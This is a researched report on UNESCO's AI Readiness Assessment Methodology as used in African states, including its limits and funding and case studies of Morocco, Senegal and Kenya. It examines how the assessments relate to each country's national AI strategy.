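# UNESCO's AI readiness assessments in African states, 2023–2025

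## How the assessments work and which African states have made them

Since 2023, UNESCO (the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization) has helped governments work out how well prepared they are to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence ethically. It uses the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire with a procedure for answering it. Each country's readiness assessment begins with a launch event and ends with an assessment report containing findings and recommendations.

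Few African governments had their own AI policy when the RAM appeared. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) reports that by the end of 2022 only Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia had adopted a national AI strategy, meaning a published plan for developing, using and governing AI.

### Where the RAM comes from

The RAM is meant to help put into practice UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding standard that the organisation's member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation consists of values and principles followed by eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the environment, education and health. In paragraph 49, the member states acknowledged that countries would start from different points and instructed UNESCO to develop a method any interested state could use to establish its own position. They described readiness there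 as "a dynamic status", so an assessment describes a country at one point in time and a government can repeat it.

UNESCO's secretariat drafted the questions with more than 20 outside experts, launched the tool in Prague in December 2022 and published the full text as the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (RAM) in 2023. The RAM is used to assess a country as a whole, while a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, is used to assess particular AI systems.

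In Africa, the work falls under Priority Africa, UNESCO's standing commitment to put the continent first in its programmes. Flagship Programme 4 of Priority Africa's operational strategy for 2022–2029 deals with new technologies and includes carrying out the Recommendation. According to UNESCO's *Strategic Results Report, 2024* (2024), 47% of member states thought that the organisation's focus on Africa had grown strongly or very strongly, compared with 93% for its other global priority, gender equality.

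UNESCO had already surveyed African governments about their AI needs in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021), which collected answers from 32 countries. AI was a priority in the national development plans of 21 of them, and 22 reported a legal framework for personal data, but only nine had any measures against algorithmic bias. Twenty-six reported a serious shortage of people able to deal with AI ethics. All 32 wanted UNESCO's help in building skills and institutions, and 26 wanted policy advice. The answers were self-reported, and each country was represented by one respondent's answers. The RAM is more demanding because, for most policy questions, the people filling it in must name the law or strategy and link to it.

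### One assessment, step by step

UNESCO set out the procedure in an annex to the RAM. It wrote the annex for its own field offices as an example to adapt, so practice varies.

A country joins by asking, or after UNESCO's headquarters and field offices agree on it as a candidate. UNESCO staff then seek high-level political backing, because the people collecting the answers will need ministries to cooperate. They also assemble the National Stakeholder Team, which ideally includes a UNESCO specialist, a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO, an official from the ministry in charge of AI, officials from ministries such as education and research, academics from law, public policy, economics and computer science, and people from civil society and business.

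A local consultant can coordinate the team and turn its contributions into one text. UNESCO is not quite consistent about who is in charge. In the body of the RAM, a consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support, but in the annex the team leads and the consultant is optional. In Africa, outside experts have done much of the work. UNESCO appointed the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research group, to lead the work in nine states, according to the group's *Annual Report 2024* (2025): Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Egypt's lead expert was Farahat, a lawyer who belongs to AI Ethics Experts without Borders, a pool of advisers that UNESCO set up (Farahat, *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research*, 2026). Sharing one contractor should make the nine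 countries' reports easier to compare, but it also means that all nine governments rely on the same small group of people for their assessments.

The public part begins with a national launch event. Senior politicians declare their support, UNESCO introduces and trains the team, and the participants agree on a plan with milestones. A mid-term workshop may follow, where the team looks for missing answers and, if a ministry has been slow to release data, goes back to the senior officials who promised support. At a validation workshop near the end, the authors ask a wider group to comment on a draft report. UNESCO also presents the Ethical Impact Assessment there, hoping the country will adopt it.

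The final report describes the country's position in each of five dimensions and includes a roadmap, which names the institutions that the government should create or strengthen. UNESCO draws up the roadmap in consultation with the government, and it is meant to reflect the country's own priorities. Nothing obliges the government to follow it. The report then goes to the main parties in the country and onto UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a website that, in the description given in the ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, will host the results from every participating country. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunication agency.)

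Assessments vary widely in how long they take. Angola's study lasted six months. Namibia was in a group that started in 2023, and its report came out in mid-2025.

### What the questionnaire covers

The RAM opens with five general questions, including which ministry is responsible for AI and whether the government informs people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest falls under the five dimensions: legal and regulatory; social and cultural; scientific and educational; economic; and technological and infrastructural. Each dimension combines statistics with open questions about policy.

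The legal dimension is the part of the assessment most relevant to a national AI strategy. The team must state whether the country has a strategy and, if so, answer ten further questions about it. The team reports whether anyone has assessed how well the strategy works, and whether it has an ethical component, refers to human rights, and requires impact assessments before AI is used in certain fields. The team also reports whether a diverse group wrote the strategy and whether they consulted academics, business and civil society. The remaining four questions cover execution, namely whether the strategy has a detailed implementation plan, a body to lead the work, a budget for the measures, and provisions for monitoring and evaluation. A strategy that lacks these four is mostly a statement of intent, even if it meets every criterion on ethics and consultation.

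A country without an AI strategy answers the same questions about the nearest equivalent, such as a digital strategy. Its government can also use the questions as a specification when it writes an AI strategy.

For the social and cultural dimension, the team reports the gap between men and women in internet use and whether there is enough online material in the country's indigenous languages to train AI systems. The scientific and educational indicators include research spending as a share of GDP and the number of university programmes with a module on the ethics of AI or a related subject. The economic dimension covers the share of job advertisements that require AI skills and any strategy for AI's effect on the labour market. The technological indicators include the share of the population with electricity and the distance in kilometres to the closest data centre.

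Some indicators do not suit these countries. UNESCO also asks for the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" (the title given to the best competitors on a data-science website) per head, and the number of papers per head at a specialised American-run conference on algorithmic fairness. Both figures are likely to be at or near zero in many African states, which gives a minister little to act on. The questions on electricity and language data are much closer to decisions a government can take.

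### Limits of the method

The RAM has no overall score or ranking because UNESCO wants countries to exchange experience and start collecting data they lack, and it sees comparison as a way for them to learn from each other on specific topics. As a result, readers cannot easily tell from a report whether a country did well, and officials have supplied their own figures. When Angola's final report came out in June 2026, allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026) put the country's preparedness at more than 83%. UNESCO's national consultant had classed 50.9% of the indicators as effectively prepared, 32.7% as partially prepared and 16% as not prepared. The 83% figure combines the first two groups, so it counts partial preparation as preparation, and the RAM contains no rule for such a calculation. That same month, according to Whitehead's *Nigeria Ranks Best in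 Africa for AI Governance* (2026), Nigeria's government used the launch of its report to announce that the country ranked best in Africa for AI governance, a claim the assessment cannot support because it does not rank countries.

Many of the statistics are second-hand. UNESCO takes internet figures from the ITU, scores for online services and public participation from the UN's e-government survey, and a cybersecurity score from a blog post on the consumer website Comparitech. Its staff can fill in many of these numbers before the team starts. UNESCO argues that the value lies in combining existing indices with other evidence, and governments may correct outdated figures. That is reasonable, but anyone could have compiled a good part of a report without visiting the country. The new information comes mainly from the open questions and the consultations.

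UNESCO also lets teams leave some questions unanswered. It acknowledges that the questionnaire is so long that a team may be unable to complete it, and requires only enough information to cover every category within each dimension. Where an international dataset omits a country, the team may use local data even if they are not fully comparable. Both allowances help countries with weak statistics finish the assessment, but they also make reports harder to compare. A missing answer can mean that no policy exists, that nobody collected the data, or that a ministry did not reply.

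The dependence on government support is the most serious of these limits. UNESCO wants senior backing so that the team can reach officials and data, and without it the assessment would probably be little more than desk research. But the government being assessed then helps choose the team, sits on it, supplies much of the evidence and negotiates the roadmap. Civil society members and the validation workshop are the main checks on its influence, and UNESCO sets no minimum for either. The reports are good evidence of which laws and programmes exist, but weaker evidence of how officials apply them or of uses of AI that a government would rather not discuss.

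Published evaluations of the RAM are hard to find, and UNESCO's general reporting does not fill the gap. In its *Strategic Results Report*, UNESCO admitted that it had no outcome indicators for 2020–2023 and that it had set some output targets so low that many results looked very good. It was much better at counting activities than at tracing their effects. In 2026 the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's oversight body, found that UNESCO still did not systematically use evaluation findings in its planning. Both criticisms concern UNESCO generally rather than the RAM, but they bear on how much weight to give the number of completed assessments.

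### Who paid

Three funders financed most of the work. UNESCO (2025) described their projects in a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in November 2025. The submission's figures are worldwide rather than specific to Africa.

| Funder | Countries, by project | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (American philanthropy) | 4, then 5, then 6 | 15 |
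| Government of Japan | 6, then 12, then 6 | 24 |
| European Commission | 18 | 18 |

That makes 57 countries if none appears twice, but UNESCO said more than 70 were using the RAM. Other donors or UNESCO's own budget must have covered the rest.

The McGovern Foundation's first four countries were Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, according to UNESCO's announcement of Chile's report. Japan's money went to Africa and small island states, with special attention to gender inequality, in a project the ITU dates to 2022–2024. Future Media News (2025) mentions a partnership with Japan in connection with Namibia's assessment. The Commission's agreement provided €4 million, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*. Divided among 18 countries, that would be roughly €220,000 each, but the €4 million also had to pay for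 the network of experts, an annual forum and training material for judges. Egypt's assessment had EU funding, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025), and Ghana's has it too, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*.

UNESCO fits each assessment to the money available, so the donor's budget affects how many workshops a country gets and whether it has its own consultant. The budget also affects the schedule. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that countries at this stage often depended more on donors or universities than on their own governments, which made their timelines uncertain.

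### Which African states have made one

In a note for an online meeting on Flagship Programme 4, UNESCO (2025) wrote that in February 2025 it was using the RAM in 22 African states, 15 had completed their assessments and nine more were interested. Kadhila (2024) had already given the figure of 22 in April 2024, in *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*. Kenya's delegation to UNESCO also gave it after a meeting that June, in *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*, and listed Comoros, Seychelles, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda as interested. Between April 2024 and February 2025, the number of interested states seems to have grown while the number of participating states stayed the same, which fits UNESCO's remark that it needed more money to include the interested states.

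UNESCO does not name the 22 or the 15 countries in its note. A partial list has to come from the Global Center, from UNESCO's regional office in Harare, which reported on six southern African countries in *A Year of Transformation*, and from announcements such as the one on Namibia in TechAfrica News (2025).

| State | Last recorded stage up to the end of 2025 | Date | Report public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
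| Kenya | Published | June 2024 | Yes | Kenya's delegation to UNESCO; Global Center on AI Governance |
| South Africa | Published | Final by end of 2024 | Yes | UNESCO; Global Center on AI Governance |
| Mozambique | Final report | By end of 2024 | Not listed as public in early 2025 | UNESCO; Global Center on AI Governance |
| Morocco | Completed | By November 2025 | Yes, by UNESCO's account | UNESCO |
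| Senegal | Completed | By November 2025 | Yes, by UNESCO's account | UNESCO |
| Namibia | Presented abroad, then at home | June and August 2025 | Presented in public | Future Media News; TechAfrica News |
| Egypt | Published | September 2025 | Yes | EU Neighbours South |
| Zimbabwe | Well advanced | End of 2024; due by March 2025 | Not in early 2025 | UNESCO |
| Botswana, Malawi | Under way | End of 2024; due by June 2025 | Not in early 2025 | UNESCO |
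| Mauritius, Rwanda | Under way | June 2024 | Not in early 2025 | Kenya's delegation to UNESCO |
| Ethiopia, Tanzania | Under way | June 2024 | Not stated | Kenya's delegation to UNESCO |
| Nigeria | Report not yet launched | Launched June 2026 | No | Whitehead |
| Angola | Report not yet presented | Presented June 2026 | No | allAfrica |

That makes seven finished reports by the end of 2025, fewer than half of the 15 that UNESCO had counted ten months earlier. Some of the gap is probably due to missing information on West and Central Africa, where neither the Harare office nor the Global Center works and assessments are less documented in English. But the Global Center's figures are also hard to reconcile with UNESCO's total. In early 2025 the Center had completed four of its nine assessments, and only those of Kenya and South Africa were public. If all nine states are among the 22, then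 11 of the other 13 must have finished for the total to reach 15. That is possible, but it would be a far higher completion rate than that of the Center, the main contractor. More likely, UNESCO counted a country as complete once a draft existed, well before anyone outside the process could read it.

It is also unclear whether the count includes North Africa. UNESCO groups Morocco, Egypt and their neighbours with the Arab States, and Sibal and Neupane noted that its Africa group does not cover the whole continent. But UNESCO's February 2025 note said it aimed to cover "all 54 African Member States", which includes North Africa, so the figures of 22 and 15 may well include it too. If they do not, Morocco and Egypt must be excluded from the comparison, which leaves five finished reports in the table against UNESCO's 15.

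## Morocco and Senegal, the two African pilots of the first funded round

Morocco and Senegal were the two African countries in the four-country pilot that the McGovern Foundation funded. Morocco had no national AI strategy when UNESCO began its assessment there in 2023, so the government could still use the findings to write one. Senegal published its strategy in 2023.

### Morocco's assessment

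The Moroccan government announced on 23 March 2022 that it would carry out the Recommendation. That November, Ghita Mezzour, the minister for digital transition and administrative reform, chaired the first meeting of a steering committee on AI ethics. Morocco joined UNESCO's pilot in April 2023. UNESCO's office for the Maghreb and Mezzour's ministry jointly organised the work, and Saida Belouali, a Moroccan expert, played a leading part in applying the questionnaire, running the workshops and writing up the results. UNESCO published the assessment report, *Rapport d'évaluation de l'état de préparation à l'intelligence artificielle*, in French in 2024 and presented it at a national conference in Rabat.

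Twenty-three ministries and agencies contributed. UNESCO reported more than 300 participants from about fifty institutions. Of these, 170 attended a day of plenary discussion and panels on 23 October 2023, while the five workshops in July and October drew 108 in total. UNESCO acknowledged that the participants were volunteers and that their views could not replace a survey. Industry representatives repeatedly warned against rigid regulation, and employers' groups wanted faster adoption. Others worried about the mass collection of personal data and about who controls the country's data and cloud services.

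According to The North Africa Post's *UNESCO presents Morocco's AI Readiness Assessment Report*, Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, said at the Rabat conference that Morocco was the first African and Arab country to implement the Recommendation. She had been more careful in her foreword to the report, where she called Morocco one of the first countries in the world to announce that it would implement the Recommendation, and the first in Africa and the Arab states to complete the assessment and its report.

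The foreword is easier to defend. Three days after the 2022 announcement, Latrech (2022) wrote in *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics* that Morocco had implemented the Recommendation. The steering committee had not yet met and UNESCO had not launched the RAM, so "implemented" can't have meant much more than a public commitment. UNESCO has not defined when a country counts as having implemented the Recommendation. The claim that Morocco was first to finish an assessment is firmer. UNESCO dated its summary of Morocco's indicators March 2024, three months before Kenya's report appeared, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

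### What UNESCO found in Morocco

In Rabat, Ramos praised Morocco largely for its open data, connectivity and number of women in engineering. These are real strengths, but each needs some qualification.

Morocco ranked 35th of 195 countries in the 2022 index of Open Data Watch, a group that rates official statistics. It has had a national open data portal since 2011, and a 2018 law gives citizens and legal foreign residents the right to request information from public bodies. Morocco does much worse at using digital tools to involve people in decisions, ranking 128th of 193 in the UN's index of online participation. The World Bank scored the country's data products at 86 and the infrastructure behind them at 45.

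UNESCO reported that 87.4% of households had internet access, 91.6% in towns and 77.3% in the countryside. It also cited an internet penetration rate of 106.8% for September 2023, which can exceed 100% because it counts subscriptions rather than people. Phones account for much of this access. Only 48.1% of rural households had a computer or tablet, compared with 82.7% of urban ones, a gap that matters more for people who want to build AI systems than for those who only use them.

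The figure for women is the easiest to misread. In 2018, women made up 42.2% of Morocco's engineering graduates, according to OECD data, against 26.1% in France and 20.4% in the United States. Ramos presented this in Rabat as the share of women among engineers, and UNESCO wrote in the report's summary that 42% of girls had graduated in engineering. The figure covers only one year's graduates, so it does not show how many women work in AI, and UNESCO found that Morocco needed better data on AI talent in general. UNESCO also called the gap between men's and women's internet use negligible in one place and significant in another because it used two sources. In the telecoms regulator's survey, 88% of women and 91.8% of men used the internet. The Digital Gender Gaps index, on which 1 means parity, put Morocco at about 0.78.

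The legal findings were more critical. Morocco has no law on AI, though it has the four basic laws for online activity that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, tracks: electronic transactions, consumer protection, data protection and cybercrime. UNESCO's main concern about the data protection law, which dates from 2009, was inferred data. An AI system can combine non-personal information to deduce something private about someone who never agreed to reveal it, and a law based on consent is poorly suited to that. Morocco also has no specific rules on liability for harm caused by AI. Victims must rely on ordinary civil liability, which is hard to use when a system is opaque and several companies were involved. There are no specific rules for government purchases of AI either, although public procurement amounts to 15–17% of GDP.

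UNESCO also noted that the 2009 law exempts data processing for national defence and state security. None of its recommendations address the exemption, even though it named facial recognition surveillance among the threats to civil rights. The omission may reflect the limits of an assessment that a ministry helps to run.

In the rest of the social and cultural dimension, UNESCO found no policy on using AI to preserve heritage or indigenous languages, no measures against AI's environmental effects and no data on whether Moroccans trust AI.

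Moroccan AI research has grown quickly from a small base. Researchers there published 1,123 papers on AI in 2022, according to the OECD. UNESCO gave the starting point as 89 papers, but dated that figure to 2012 in one passage and to 2012–2017 in another, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. Spending on research and development was about 0.75% of GDP, and UNESCO identified only one sizeable public programme for AI research, Al Khawarizmi, with funding of 50 million dirhams. Universities and engineering schools offered about 36 master's and engineering courses in AI and related fields, but few of them taught AI ethics.

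Morocco attracted less venture capital for AI than Tunisia or Egypt, and young engineers were leaving the country. Its finance ministry had forecast in 2020 that 34.8% of jobs were highly likely to be automated within about fifteen years. Morocco's infrastructure was better than most of the region's. UNESCO counted five data centres, three of them in Casablanca, and described the supercomputer at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University as Africa's most powerful. It still thought AI would require more hosting capacity and better telecommunications.

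### The 17 recommendations

UNESCO sorted its recommendations into four kinds.

| Kind | Numbers | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 1–4 | Adapt laws to inferred data and online platforms; audits, certification and regulatory sandboxes; monitoring of ethical effects; liability rules for AI |
| Institutions and data | 5–8 | Link AI to the coming digital strategy; reusable public datasets; local data and research on local languages; international cooperation |
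| Skills and investment | 9–12 | Training for specialists and teachers; research funding; lifelong learning; public–private partnerships |
| Inclusion and well-being | 13–17 | Guard against bias; digital health; socially useful applications; culture and the environment; farming and energy |

The regulatory proposals are the most specific. UNESCO suggested a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out a new product under supervision while some of the usual rules are suspended, to address industry's fear of rigid law. It also suggested pilot data trusts, in which a trustee manages pooled data on behalf of the people and organisations that supply it. On liability, it referred Moroccan legislators to a European Commission proposal that would have courts presume a causal link in some cases and give victims easier access to evidence.

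Many of the other recommendations are closer to general encouragement, such as "stimulate and support" public–private partnership. None of the 17 has a deadline or a budget, and UNESCO seldom named the body that should act. It did so in the fifth, proposing that the new commission in charge of the digital strategy also take on AI so that the two would not develop separately. The lack of deadlines and named bodies makes it hard to check later whether the government followed the advice.

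### What Morocco did next

The government was still preparing its digital strategy, Maroc Digital 2030, when UNESCO completed the report. At the launch, Mezzour described the report as part of that strategy and connected it with better public services, The North Africa Post reported. But the government had already announced its priorities, which were digital public services, a sovereign digital economy, broadband and a cloud policy. UNESCO cited them and advised adding AI. Agreement between the strategy and UNESCO's recommendations on those earlier priorities is therefore not evidence that the assessment changed anything. Liability rules for AI would be stronger evidence, since UNESCO found that Morocco had none.

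Morocco's later actions match UNESCO's recommendations most clearly in skills and research. Mezzour's successor, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, announced the Jazari Institutes, a national network of AI centres for training, research and applied innovation, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Rises 14 Spots in AI Readiness Index, Launches National AI Institutes*. The institutes closely match recommendations 9 and 10. But UNESCO was partly recommending that Morocco continue what it had begun. The higher education ministry had announced a national institute for AI research in 2023, before UNESCO's report came out, and two public schools dedicated to AI and digital subjects already existed.

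Seghrouchni also cited Morocco's rise of 14 places in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index as a sign that recent reforms were working. The British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles that index, which is separate from UNESCO's assessment. In the 2023 edition, Morocco ranked 88th of 193 and sixth in Africa. The minister warned that further progress depended on faster implementation and on governance.

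On 14 April 2026, Morocco's Higher Council for Education, Training and Scientific Research (CSEFRS) adopted a formal recommendation, *Pour l'adoption d'un cadre national d'orientation relatif à l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), calling for a national framework on the use of AI in teaching, training and research. Two years earlier, UNESCO had urged the country to set its training and research plans within a single vision for AI. The recommendation suggests that the council thought Morocco still lacked an adequate framework for AI in education.

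On this evidence, the assessment gave Moroccan officials a detailed inventory and an argument for including AI in a digital strategy they were already writing. It probably helped put AI ethics on the ministry's agenda, but little evidence links it to any particular measure.

### Senegal's assessment

Senegal had completed its assessment by November 2025, when UNESCO summarised the findings in two sentences of its submission to the UN. Farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas failed in rural settings and in local languages, which made them less reliable and less trusted. Women made up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which in UNESCO's view narrowed the range of perspectives in research.

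The claim about farming tools matters if it is right, because agriculture is an obvious use for AI in a country with a large rural population. But UNESCO named no tool and gave no error rate. Readiness assessments do not include tests of AI systems, so the claim must have come from the consultations or from other research. It reads more as a plausible account of how unrepresentative data causes harm than as a measured result.

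Senegal's figure for women is not directly comparable with Morocco's 42.2%, because it covers students in all STEM subjects, while Morocco's covers engineering graduates in a single year. The two countries may well differ by as much as these figures do, but the figures alone are not enough to establish it.

### A strategy before the diagnosis

Senegal's communications ministry published the country's AI strategy, running to 2028, in 2023. The strategy contains 52 planned actions, according to the OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026). They include training about 90,000 people in data science and AI, a national institute for AI research and training, a "data lake" combining public and private data by sector, and public funding for research and start-ups. The ministry also planned an AI governance body and a national ethics committee.

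It had already described Senegal's AI community as lively but fragmented, and the country's laws as mostly more than a decade old and too protective to encourage innovation. It had also said that the gap between town and country was likely to widen. UNESCO's assessment added that this divide extends to data, so better access for villages would not by itself make AI tools work there.

Senegal's assessment most likely overlapped with the drafting of its strategy and ended after the strategy was published in 2023. In Morocco, which was in the same round, the first workshop took place in July 2023 and the report came out in 2024. In Chile, UNESCO worked with the government for about a year. On a similar schedule, the Senegalese assessment would have come too late to shape the strategy. The ministry consulted experts, interested groups and the public while drafting, so some early exchange with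 UNESCO is possible, but the OECD does not mention the assessment in its account of the strategy. The OECD's list of Senegalese initiatives gives 2024 as the strategy's start year, so there is a small chance that UNESCO's work influenced the first steps of implementation.

A readiness assessment can still be useful when the strategy came first, as in Senegal and Egypt. In Chile, UNESCO wrote its recommendations explicitly for an update of the national AI policy. Senegal's government could likewise use the findings to update its strategy before 2028, or to correct actions already under way. For example, if it recruits its 90,000 trainees mainly from existing STEM courses, most of them will be men unless it sets a target for women. A data lake filled from records that ministries and companies already hold could repeat the urban and French-speaking bias that UNESCO described.

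For that to happen, someone has to compare the plan with the results. In April 2026, more than halfway through the strategy's term, the OECD recorded that nobody had evaluated it. One of its dated commitments, a national AI cluster, was due by the end of 2025. Senegal still had no review of its own when a second outside diagnosis appeared in July 2026, published by IPAR, a Senegalese research organisation. *Diagnostic du cadre politique juridique et éthique relatif à l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) covers AI policy, law and ethics in Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, and examines the strengths and weaknesses of the national strategies.

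### Senegal's strategy since 2023

The government has kept its 2023–2028 strategy. It still named the strategy in *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), an ITU abstract of August 2026, as part of the governance pillar of its approach to AI, along with membership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and a national internet governance forum. The abstract did not mention the governance body or the ethics committee planned in 2023, but because it is short, the omission is only weak evidence that neither was working. The government gave more detail on infrastructure, especially SENEGAL-AI, a service for running large language models under national control. A laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar developed the service, which runs on a Senegalese supercomputer.

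The ministry wrote the 2023 strategy to support the Plan Sénégal Émergent, the national development plan of the time. A Senegalese delegation presented a newer project, the "Senegal AI Factory", in Tokyo as part of a later digital programme, the New Deal Technologique, Bassene reported in *New Deal Technologique*. The aim is to build up an AI industry and attract investment, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the government and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar to speed up the use of AI in several essential sectors, Xalima's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported.

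The National Assembly hosted a regional workshop on regulating AI from 16 to 18 September 2026 (Koussa, *Atelier régional sur l'IA*, 2026). A few days later, the telecommunications ministry held a workshop to validate a national data-use plan it had been preparing since June (Koussa, *Données et IA*, 2026). That plan is the most direct way to act on UNESCO's finding on rural data. Officials could use it to require data from the countryside, and in languages other than French, before public money goes into a farming or health tool.

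## Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa, where other studies also fed the strategy

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, nine months after UNESCO publicly advised it to write one, a clearer sequence than in Morocco or Senegal. But the Kenyan drafters also drew on many other sources, and other organisations carried out their own assessments in Mauritius and South Africa.

### The Nairobi forum

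UNESCO presented Kenya's assessment report at the Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence, which Kenya hosted in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June 2024. Kenya was the first country in Eastern Africa to reach this stage. Thirteen ministers attended the forum. Kenya's delegation to UNESCO counted more than 700 participants, while UNESCO (2024) put the total at around 500, including those online. Ezekiel Machogu, the education minister, launched the report, but the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry) was responsible for the AI strategy.

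Gabriela Ramos, who had also spoken at the Moroccan launch, said that Kenya's "leadership in AI readiness sets a benchmark for the region", according to Biashara Leo, a Kenyan news site. The RAM does not rank countries. The site also reported that she noted Kenya's global rank of 24th in ICT. The delegation gave the rank as 24th for exports of ICT services and said that Kenya's export sales had grown by more than 11% in 2023. That rank does not measure internet access, and most Kenyans were offline.

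The participants adopted the Nairobi Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies by consensus. In it, they welcomed the use of the RAM in East Africa and called for a regional coordination mechanism, according to GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education. Ramos wanted the mechanism to also help governments act on their assessment reports.

The East African Community, a bloc of eight states, has since worked on AI policy as a region. In March 2026 its ministers adopted a declaration that supports national AI policies aligned with a regional framework and proposes a regional AI alliance, according to the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

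### What UNESCO found in Kenya

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) contains a summary of UNESCO's findings in each of the five dimensions.

| Dimension | In place | Missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers automated decisions; equality provisions in the 2010 constitution | AI-specific rules; people and institutions able to enforce them |
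| Social and cultural | No strengths listed | Women and minorities in AI; public awareness; ethical frameworks that respect cultural norms |
| Scientific and educational | A limited number of AI programmes | Research funding and coordination; curricula that match employers' needs |
| Economic | More AI start-ups; a large contribution from ICT to GDP | Investment; ICT and AI skills, for which demand far exceeds supply |
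| Technological and infrastructural | Some data centres and cloud services; at least 2G coverage for all but 2% of the population | 5G, with coverage of 0.6%; data sharing; equal internet use by men and women |

Much of this would apply to many countries. The summary has no figure for women in AI, research spending or the shortage of skilled workers, so officials could not use it to measure progress on any of them.

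In its November 2025 submission to the UN, UNESCO put internet connectivity in Kenya at 17% of the rural population and 44% of the urban population, and counted nine data centres, most of them in Nairobi. It warned that AI research could leave out most of the population if rural researchers lacked affordable infrastructure.

The rural and urban percentages, 17% and 44%, do not fit the 40.8% that the ICT ministry gave for the whole country in early 2024. They would average 40.8% only if about 88% of the population were urban, and most Kenyans live in the countryside. The figures must come from different years or different ways of counting users. The gap between town and country is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

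CIPIT's *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region* contains many of the same findings as the ministry's summary, but CIPIT took them from the strategy, so they are not independent confirmation. The paper dates UNESCO's published edition to 2025, which suggests the full text became public some time after the ceremony in Nairobi.

### Four findings and what the ministry planned

The strategy has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four supporting themes (governance, talent, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion). The ministry set objectives, projects and indicators for each, so a reader can follow UNESCO's points from diagnosis to planned action. The delegation explicitly named only one recommendation, to write a national AI strategy. The points below come from the ministry's summary, which doesn't clearly separate findings from advice.

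UNESCO saw a need for comprehensive rules specific to AI, but the ministry planned to start with a national policy on AI and emerging technologies, a "soft" regulatory framework, and sandboxes whose results would inform later rules. An AI Act would follow only "as AI matures in Kenya". The drafters' consultations help explain this caution. Focus group participants warned that overregulation could stifle small companies, and survey respondents disagreed about whether to legislate from the outset or let AI develop first.

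**Education.** UNESCO found too few AI programmes and wanted curricula closer to industry's needs. The ministry planned to add AI and data science to the curriculum at every level of schooling, train the trainers and introduce common AI courses in tertiary education. It will count the schools that offer the training but has set no target.

The ministry planned an inclusion framework covering gender, people with disabilities and other underrepresented groups. One indicator is the percentage of women in AI, but it has no starting figure or target, so the ministry could present any increase as success.

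The ministry planned a national broadband programme and three data centres suitable for AI within five years. The plan responds to UNESCO's call for investment but does not address its point about geography. It gives no location for the data centres, and its broadband indicator is a single national percentage, which could rise if service improved in towns but not in rural areas.

A fifth item looks more distinctly like UNESCO's influence. Under ethics, the ministry planned a mandatory "ethical impact assessment" for AI in the public sector. UNESCO's companion tool to the RAM has the same name. The ministry did not credit UNESCO with the idea, and respondents to the drafters' survey had also asked for regular impact assessments. Still, the shared name is better evidence of UNESCO's influence than agreement on skills or investment, which almost any adviser would have recommended.

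### Where else the Kenyan strategy came from

Kenya had committed to an AI strategy before UNESCO recommended one. A government taskforce reported on AI and blockchain in 2019, and the National Digital Master Plan for 2022–2032 then called for a national AI strategy covering topics such as research, safety, access to datasets, ethics, standards and human capital. Most of these topics reappear as themes or objectives in the 2025 strategy. When the delegation announced UNESCO's recommendation in June 2024, it added that the process had already started. Officials may have seen a draft of UNESCO's assessment before the announcement, so UNESCO could have sped up their work.

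The drafters also collected much evidence themselves. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, ran the project for the ministry, with Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi as lead consultant. The drafters began with three large workshops, whose participants elected a working group of specialists that met six times. Meanwhile, they interviewed officials and development partners, held focus groups with industry, academics and civil society, and went to town hall meetings in county innovation hubs. They also ran an online survey that drew responses from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties.

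The drafters used all this to compile a list of strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, from which they derived the strategy's actions. UNESCO's work could have influenced the strategy in this way. The drafters cited "AI readiness assessments", without specifying which, as evidence that Kenya invested too little in AI research. But interviewees made the same complaint, and also mentioned poor data and a shortage of skilled people. Because the sources agree, readers cannot tell from the text which one persuaded the drafters.

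In the credits, the ministry thanked the German development ministry, the European Union, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry, but not UNESCO. Germany and the EU financed the document through GIZ, the German development agency, which also had a seat on the steering committee. No one from UNESCO is listed on that committee or in the working group. Some members may have contributed to both exercises, but the two had different lead ministries and funders.

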